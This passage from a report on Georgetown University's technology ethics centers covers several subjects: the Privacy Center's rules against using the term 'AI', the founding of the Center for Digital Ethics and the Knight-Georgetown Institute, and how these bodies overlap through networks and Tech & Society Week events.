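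The program opened in fall 2022 with a major and a concentration for computer science students and a minor open to anyone. Jason Farr, a postdoctoral fellow who also worked on Singh's classroom exercises, taught the introductory course, The Hoya reported. The program now belongs to the College of Arts & Sciences and has 80 students, according to Georgetown University's *Technology, Ethics, and Society Program*. The program is the most lasting product of Ethics Lab's teaching on technology, because it has its own faculty, donors and degrees and no longer depends on the lab. It is not a joint project with any of the policy centers.

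### The Privacy Center's research and its break with "AI"

The Privacy Center investigates how governments and companies watch people, and publishes its findings to change the law. It became widely known for its work on police face recognition. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report based on records requests to more than 100 police departments, estimated that half of American adults were in face recognition networks that police could search. A later report, *American Dragnet*, examined surveillance by US immigration authorities.

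In March 2022, the center's executive director, Emily Tucker, announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence," "AI" and "machine learning." Her essay explaining the decision became the most read contribution of the year at the website Tech Policy Press, according to Tech & Society.

*Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022) began with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell from written answers which of two hidden players is a computer. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but he predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would talk of thinking machines without expecting anyone to contradict them. Tucker argued that people had begun to talk this way because of marketing, not any scientific advance. In her view, companies were applying enormous processing power to data that weak regulation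 had let them collect, and selling the result as intelligence.

She thought this language did practical harm. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues, had found that people knew an algorithm needs "good data" but did not seem to realize that somebody had built the algorithm. Some saw its predictions as a kind of fortune-telling. Tucker concluded that the public did not know what AI was and assumed it was smarter than they were. People who believe this are less likely to challenge a computer's decision about their benefits or their job. She argued that this suits companies with products to sell and governments that want more surveillance.

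The Privacy Center adopted four rules to replace the terms. The table paraphrases Tucker's own examples.

| Rule | Wording to avoid | Wording to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the technology | Face recognition uses AI | Companies train algorithms on huge datasets to match pictures of faces |
| Admit what secrecy hides | Employers use AI to analyze workers' emotions | Employers use software advertised as able to label emotions, and its sellers keep the method secret |
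| Name the company | States use AI to check the identity of people who claim unemployment benefits | States hire ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching product |
| Describe people as the ones who act | Machine learning | Machine training |

Others have since made similar arguments. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) calls "AI" a marketing term and wants people to name particular kinds of system and use "automated systems" as the general label. Its proposal shows that people still need a word for the whole group, which is a difficulty for Tucker's rules. The rules work well for a face-matching product with one use, but less well for a general-purpose model that can write software, summarize medical records and plan a trip.

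Part of Tucker's case is also out of date. She wrote that there was no sign of a computer people would reliably mistake for a human, and that computers were not yet capable of anything similar to human intelligence. AI systems can now pass as human in conversation and do better than most people at many kinds of intellectual work, so marketing alone no longer explains why people call them intelligent. Her argument about responsibility still holds because it does not depend on the machines being weak. The people a system affects need to know who chose to buy it and who profits from it, however capable it is.

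### Two ways of approaching the same technology

Ethics Lab uses the term "AI" freely, including in the titles of its courses. It usually asks under what conditions a use of technology would be acceptable. In the facial recognition case it used with CSET, for example, participants could advise a city council to refuse the system or accept it with safeguards. Someone following the Privacy Center's rules would first ask other questions, for example which company supplies the system, where the company got its photographs, and what it refuses to disclose.

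The case for Ethics Lab's approach is that many decisions have no obvious right answer, and the people making them need practice weighing values against each other. Data on poverty or migration can do a lot of good, so a researcher who only learns to object will do little to help the people it describes. Students and officials are also more likely to use a method they can apply to their current work. The weakness is that participants take many facts as given. In a classroom, the organizers supply a description of the product, and participants can attach conditions to it with some confidence.

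A real city council may not have such a description. If a company treats its method as a trade secret, the council cannot tell whether the safeguards address the actual risks, or check later whether they worked. This is the best argument for the Privacy Center's approach, which starts by finding out what a system does and who controls it. Investigators can also discover uses that nobody submitted for approval. But exposing a practice does not settle what should replace it, and someone still has to decide how much privacy to give up for safer streets or a better benefits program. The two approaches would work well together, with the Privacy Center supplying facts and Ethics Lab helping people decide what to do about them.

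Ethics Lab and the Privacy Center have no known joint projects or events, and the lab does not list the center among its partners. The lab did work with another Georgetown Law body, the Institute for Technology Law & Policy, on a subject close to the center's own. Their 2022–23 project, described in Ethics Lab's *Apply Now! Undergraduate Fritz Fellowships*, explored a freedom of information law for private companies. Such a law could force technology firms to release some of the information that Tucker complained was missing.

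The nearest thing to a shared event came later, and it involved the undergraduate program that Ethics Lab had incubated rather than the lab itself. Georgetown University's *Welcome to Technology, Ethics and Society* announced that the program would host a careers talk on October 26, 2026 with Stevie Glaberson, the Privacy Center's director of research and advocacy. None of this suggests a quarrel. The lab and the center may have had little occasion to work together, because the lab mostly teaches students and professionals while the center investigates surveillance and campaigns against it.

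## New centers and two overlapping networks, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, Georgetown opened the Center for Digital Ethics, which is separate from the Kennedy Institute, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), which turns research on technology into material for policymakers. It also formed a second network, for its ethics centers. Kennedy Institute scholars now occasionally appear at events with the Center for Digital Ethics, but their links to CSET, MDI, the Privacy Center and KGI still run almost entirely through Ethics Lab and its director, Maggie Little.

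### The case for a separate center

Provost Robert Groves argued for the Center for Digital Ethics and announced a search for three professors in an essay for Georgetown University, probably in late 2021. He argued that digital technology gave Georgetown another chance to help define a field, as it had with bioethics. The search opened in November 2021, according to Georgetown's *Chair, Technology, Ethics and Society* (2021).

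Groves wanted to know what the owners of personal data owe to the people it affects, whether people have a civic duty to let others use their data for the common good, and who decides what the common good is. He ruled out destroying all personal data, which would end its useful applications, and publishing all of it, which could do people great harm. The new center would look for workable rules between these extremes. Computer scientists, lawyers, statisticians, social scientists and philosophers would share one space, develop theory, design courses and convene leaders from the information industry, defense and regulation.

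The history of bioethics supports part of this plan, because the institute showed that a university center can help build a field with a textbook, an annual course and a library, none of which is specific to medicine. That history is weaker evidence for his hope that companies will one day employ digital ethicists. Hospital ethicists advise clinicians who already owe a duty to their patients, and those patients can usually refuse treatment. A software company's decision may affect millions of people at once. Many of them, such as job applicants screened by a program, are not its customers and have no practical way to refuse.

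Consent therefore resolves fewer questions in digital ethics than in medicine. Groves even raised the possibility of a civic duty to share data, which would limit a person's freedom to refuse. Such questions require law and political theory at least as much as clinical ethics. Georgetown also had less of a head start in digital ethics than it had in bioethics. The institute opened when bioethics barely existed, whereas Harvard was already teaching ethics within computer science courses by 2019.

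In Georgetown University's *A Network for Practical Ethics*, Groves explained how the new center would relate to the institute. An outside review had praised Georgetown's past work in practical ethics and prompted discussion of how to extend it. The institute, directed by the physician and philosopher Daniel Sulmasy, would recruit from disciplines beyond philosophy, starting with two tenure-line searches. The digital center would have three searches, and its new professors could hold tenure in computer science, law, philosophy or another department.

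A separate center could attract computer scientists and lawyers who might not want a post at an institute known for medical ethics, but it duplicated some of the work of Ethics Lab, which had taught the ethics of technology for most of a decade. Ethics Lab stayed inside the institute on much weaker terms. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *Ethics Lab Assistant Professor* advertised a job at the lab for fall 2022 that was off the tenure line and "contingent on funding." Georgetown had used the institute's history to argue for the separate center, which the institute does not run, and gave that center the secure jobs that Ethics Lab lacked.

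### The center's people and partners

Georgetown established the Center for Digital Ethics in 2022. Laura DeNardis arrived that July as the first holder of a chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society. The gift that funded the chair also paid Ethics Lab to plan the undergraduate program, according to Georgetown University's *Leading the conversation on technology, ethics, and society*. DeNardis became the center's first director in 2023. She studied engineering before taking a doctorate in science and technology studies, according to the center's announcement of her appointment. She specializes in internet governance, which concerns who controls the shared technical systems that keep the internet running.

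Laura DeNardis argued in Georgetown University's *Laura DeNardis Named Director of the Center for Digital Ethics* that digital technology had moved from screens into the physical world, including cardiac devices, and that human safety was now at stake. A hackable heart implant concerns both computer security experts and bioethicists, so medical technology is an obvious subject for joint work between the center and the institute.

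Four other professors lead the center with DeNardis: the philosopher Will Fleisher, the technology scholar Meg Jones, and the computer scientists Cal Newport and Yoshi Kohno. Kohno joined in August 2025. The Center for Digital Ethics' *People* page also lists 18 affiliated professors, among them Little, Lisa Singh of MDI and Dewey Murdick, CSET's former director. Of these, only Little has a listed post at the Kennedy Institute. The center's communications director also works for the institute, and its operations manager also works for KGI. These arrangements are not joint research, though they save money and may help colleagues hear about each other's plans.

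The center's most regular partners are the Georgetown Humanities Initiative and the University of Pennsylvania. It runs a series of talks called "What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?" with the Initiative and sponsors an annual workshop with Penn. PhilEvents' *4th Annual Penn-Georgetown Digital Ethics Workshop* lists the latest workshop for April 3 and 4, 2026.

In April 2026, the Center for Digital Ethics also hosted Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, according to its *All News and Announcements*. Bender rejects the term "artificial intelligence" for reasons similar to the Privacy Center's, but there is no sign that the Privacy Center helped organize the talk. In September 2026, the center reported on its first Fritz Digital Ethics Forum, about protecting children on social media without giving up free expression or privacy. The center did not name the institute among its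 partners for any of these events.

### The Knight-Georgetown Institute

In early 2023, the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and the arts, asked for proposals for a central hub for research on information and technology, and Georgetown's won. That May, Georgetown University's *Georgetown, Knight Foundation Commit $30M to New Institute on Tech Policy* (2023) announced that the two would jointly commit $30 million, but did not give each one's share. The foundation had already committed more than $94 million over four years to a network of researchers at over 60 institutions, whose work a hub could draw on.

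Paul Ohm, a law professor who was then faculty director of the Tech & Society Initiative, said academics had made progress on many problems but mostly talked to each other, so "great ideas are left on the table." KGI would train researchers to work with policymakers, introduce the two groups, and produce short, usable versions of research. Suppose a team finds that one way of ranking videos keeps teenagers awake at night. A legislator may never see the journal article, but a summary of which design features caused the problem could help someone draft a bill.

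Georgetown and the foundation chose Alissa Cooper as the first executive director within a year of the announcement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Knight–Georgetown Institute Appoints Alissa Cooper as Inaugural Executive Director*. Cooper had been a vice president at the networking company Cisco and chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.

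Soyica Colbert, a Georgetown vice president at the time, said the Tech & Society Initiative helped draw the foundation to Georgetown. Little had co-founded that initiative, so the institute's circle had an indirect part in KGI's origin. The planners also wanted KGI to influence how industry leaders think about ethics, a subject on which Ethics Lab already ran workshops. But as examples of Georgetown centers already doing this kind of work, the university named CSET, the Beeck Center and the law school's Institute for Technology Law & Policy (the Tech Institute), not Ethics Lab.

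KGI has no documented joint project or event with the Kennedy Institute or Ethics Lab. The only direct tie was Little's seat on KGI's Steering Council, whose volunteers advise Cooper, the foundation and the provost on strategy. An early version of KGI's *Steering Council* list, from when Groves was still provost, includes her, but by December 2025 KGI no longer listed her.

### Two networks with one center in common

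The Tech & Society Initiative's *Contributing Programs* lists ten member programs, including Ethics Lab and all the technology policy centers, but not the Kennedy Institute under its own name. The Center for Digital Ethics' *Affiliated Programs & Networks* still gives the number as seven, probably from before the initiative grew.

The institute belongs to the Emergent Ethics Network instead. Groves wanted this network because he expected the ethics centers' subjects to overlap. Climate change could spread diseases to new regions, for example, which would concern both environmental and medical ethicists. He also mentioned machine learning on medical records. A hospital might train a program on old records to spot infections sooner, though the patients never agreed to that use. A bioethicist could advise on what the hospital owes those patients, and a computer scientist on whether someone could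 identify them from the data.

Groves proposed that the centers share professors, research assistants and administrators. One reader who worked at Georgetown welcomed the plan in a comment and said that people outside the university did not know which of its ethics centers to call. The directors of the four centers run the network and take turns leading it, beginning with Sulmasy, according to the Emergent Ethics Network's *People*.

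| Body | Tech & Society | Emergent Ethics Network |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy Institute of Ethics | Only through Ethics Lab | Yes |
| Ethics Lab | Yes | Only through the institute |
| Center for Digital Ethics | Yes | Yes |
| CSET | Yes | No |
| Privacy Center | Yes | No |
| MDI | Yes | No |
| KGI | Yes | No |
| Pellegrino Center for Clinical Bioethics | No | Yes |
| Environmental Justice Commons | No | Yes |

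Several people sit on more than one steering group. The next table combines the network's leadership with KGI's council as of December 2025 and the Tech & Society committee as of April 2026, from the Tech & Society Initiative's *People*.

| Person | Main post | Tech & Society | Emergent Ethics Network | KGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura DeNardis | Director, Center for Digital Ethics | Member | One of four leaders | Member |
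| Maggie Little | Director, Ethics Lab | Chair | None | Former member |
| Paul Ohm | Professor, Georgetown Law | Member | None | Member |
| Lynn Overmann | Executive director, Beeck Center | Member | None | Member |
| Soyica Colbert | Interim provost | Convener | None | Member |

DeNardis is the only person in all three groups. Sulmasy, who directs the Kennedy Institute, sits on neither technology group, so the institute depends on DeNardis and Little to learn what the policy centers are planning. The committee list is an imperfect guide to who attends, since it still named Murdick as CSET's head seven months after Helen Toner replaced him.

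The Tech & Society committee also includes Cooper, Singh and Emily Tucker, who runs the Privacy Center. Little therefore has a regular way to meet the heads of KGI, MDI and the Privacy Center, but of the three only MDI has run a project with Ethics Lab. The MDI Scholars pilot seems to have resulted more from Singh's friendship with Little than from any committee.

Membership can still be useful in other ways. In Georgetown University's *Innovation, Policy and Ethics Topics of Inaugural Tech & Society Week*, Murdick said that the initiative's support helped CSET deliver its analysis to policymakers. He also said that the university's wider network helped CSET recruit staff and meet officials.

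### Tech & Society Week

The initiative has held Tech & Society Week every spring since April 2022. The week's calendar combines events from across Georgetown, many of which have a single host. A center listed in the program took part in the week but did not necessarily work with the other centers.

Ethics Lab took part in this looser sense. It helped with the programming in 2022, according to The Hoya's *Tech and Society Week Connects Variety of Students and Departments*. In April 2024, it held a workshop in its own rooms, "Into the Woods with Generative AI," in which students and faculty mapped how the technology might change higher education. The Tech & Society Initiative listed the lab as the only host. The Privacy Center was also the sole host of a panel on the history of worker surveillance the day before. The initiative's 2025 program included no Ethics Lab events.

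The second Tech & Society Week, in March 2023, ended with a digital ethics workshop with speakers from philosophy, business ethics and computer science, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown hosts second annual Tech & Society week* (2023). This was probably the first of the workshops with Pennsylvania, since the second was in 2024.

Other events had several hosts. In 2024, CSET, the Beeck Center and the Tech Institute presented plans for a series of roundtables on how the government hires AI experts and buys and uses AI tools. On March 17, 2025, MDI, CSET and the Center for Digital Ethics held a panel, "AI Hazards: Understanding AI Incidents," according to the Tech & Society Initiative. The speakers were to discuss harms AI had already caused, how researchers record and analyze them, and gaps in those records.

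The 2025 panel is the clearest case of an ethics center working with both CSET and MDI, the two policy centers that had earlier run projects with Ethics Lab. The ethics partner this time was the Center for Digital Ethics, so CSET and MDI can now find an ethics partner outside the Kennedy Institute. One panel is a much smaller undertaking than the three workshops Ethics Lab ran with CSET, and it does not show that the new center has taken over the lab's role.

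The 2026 week began on March 23. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) organized a panel on whether the design of social media feeds makes politics more hostile, according to its announcement. Students from several schools gave six-minute talks about their research at an event Ohm helped lead, according to Georgetown Law's *Grand Rounds* (2026).

On March 26, MDI, the computer science department and the College of Arts & Sciences hosted "The Problem of AI," a discussion of how the college should teach AI. DeNardis and Singh both spoke, according to the Center for Digital Ethics' *2026 Tech & Society Week* (2026). DeNardis was preparing a course with nearly the same title, modeled on "The Problem of God," which all Georgetown undergraduates take.

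The Kennedy Institute held a conference that day, also at Georgetown, in honor of Tom Beauchamp. It had no hosts in common with the AI discussion. James Childress spoke about how he and Beauchamp had written *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, according to the institute's *Program and Schedule for Beauchamp Festschrift March 26, 2026*. Groves, by then Georgetown's interim president, gave a welcome.

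### The institute's own events on technology

The Emergent Ethics Network has brought the institute closer to digital ethics, though slowly. Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who created the internet, gave the network's first lecture on April 2, 2025, about three years after Groves described the plan. All four directors, including Sulmasy and DeNardis, then joined him to discuss trust, accessibility, vulnerability, security and sustainability, according to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *"Father of the internet" Vint Cerf speaks on emerging ethical issues* (2025).

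In March 2026, the network announced its second lecture, by Cristina Richie. She teaches the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh and previously taught bioethics in the United States, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Cristina Richie*. She also works on green bioethics, which considers the environmental effects of medical care. The institute still listed the lecture as upcoming on March 31, so it probably took place in April.

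Jason Farr, who teaches at Georgetown's environmental institute and is a fellow at Ethics Lab, was due to talk with Richie after the lecture. By June 2026, the Emergent Ethics Network's *All News and Announcements* had listed only these two events.

The most direct link came in the institute's Intensive Bioethics Course that June. Its final afternoon included an hour on "AI and Health Care" with DeNardis and Myles Sheehan, according to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *Program Schedule*. Sheehan directs the Pellegrino Center and is a senior clinical scholar at the institute. This time a technology center had a place in the institute's central teaching program, not only in the work of Ethics Lab. The course suited the subject because it has long drawn health care professionals, who will have to decide whether to trust such systems.

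One of the course's nine main talks was about AI. The others covered topics such as life-sustaining treatment, mistrust and public health. None of the headlines of the ten latest items in the Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *All News and Announcements*, from March to September 2026, mentions AI. The items include new appointments in nursing ethics and Christian ethics and a new edition of a medical ethics textbook.
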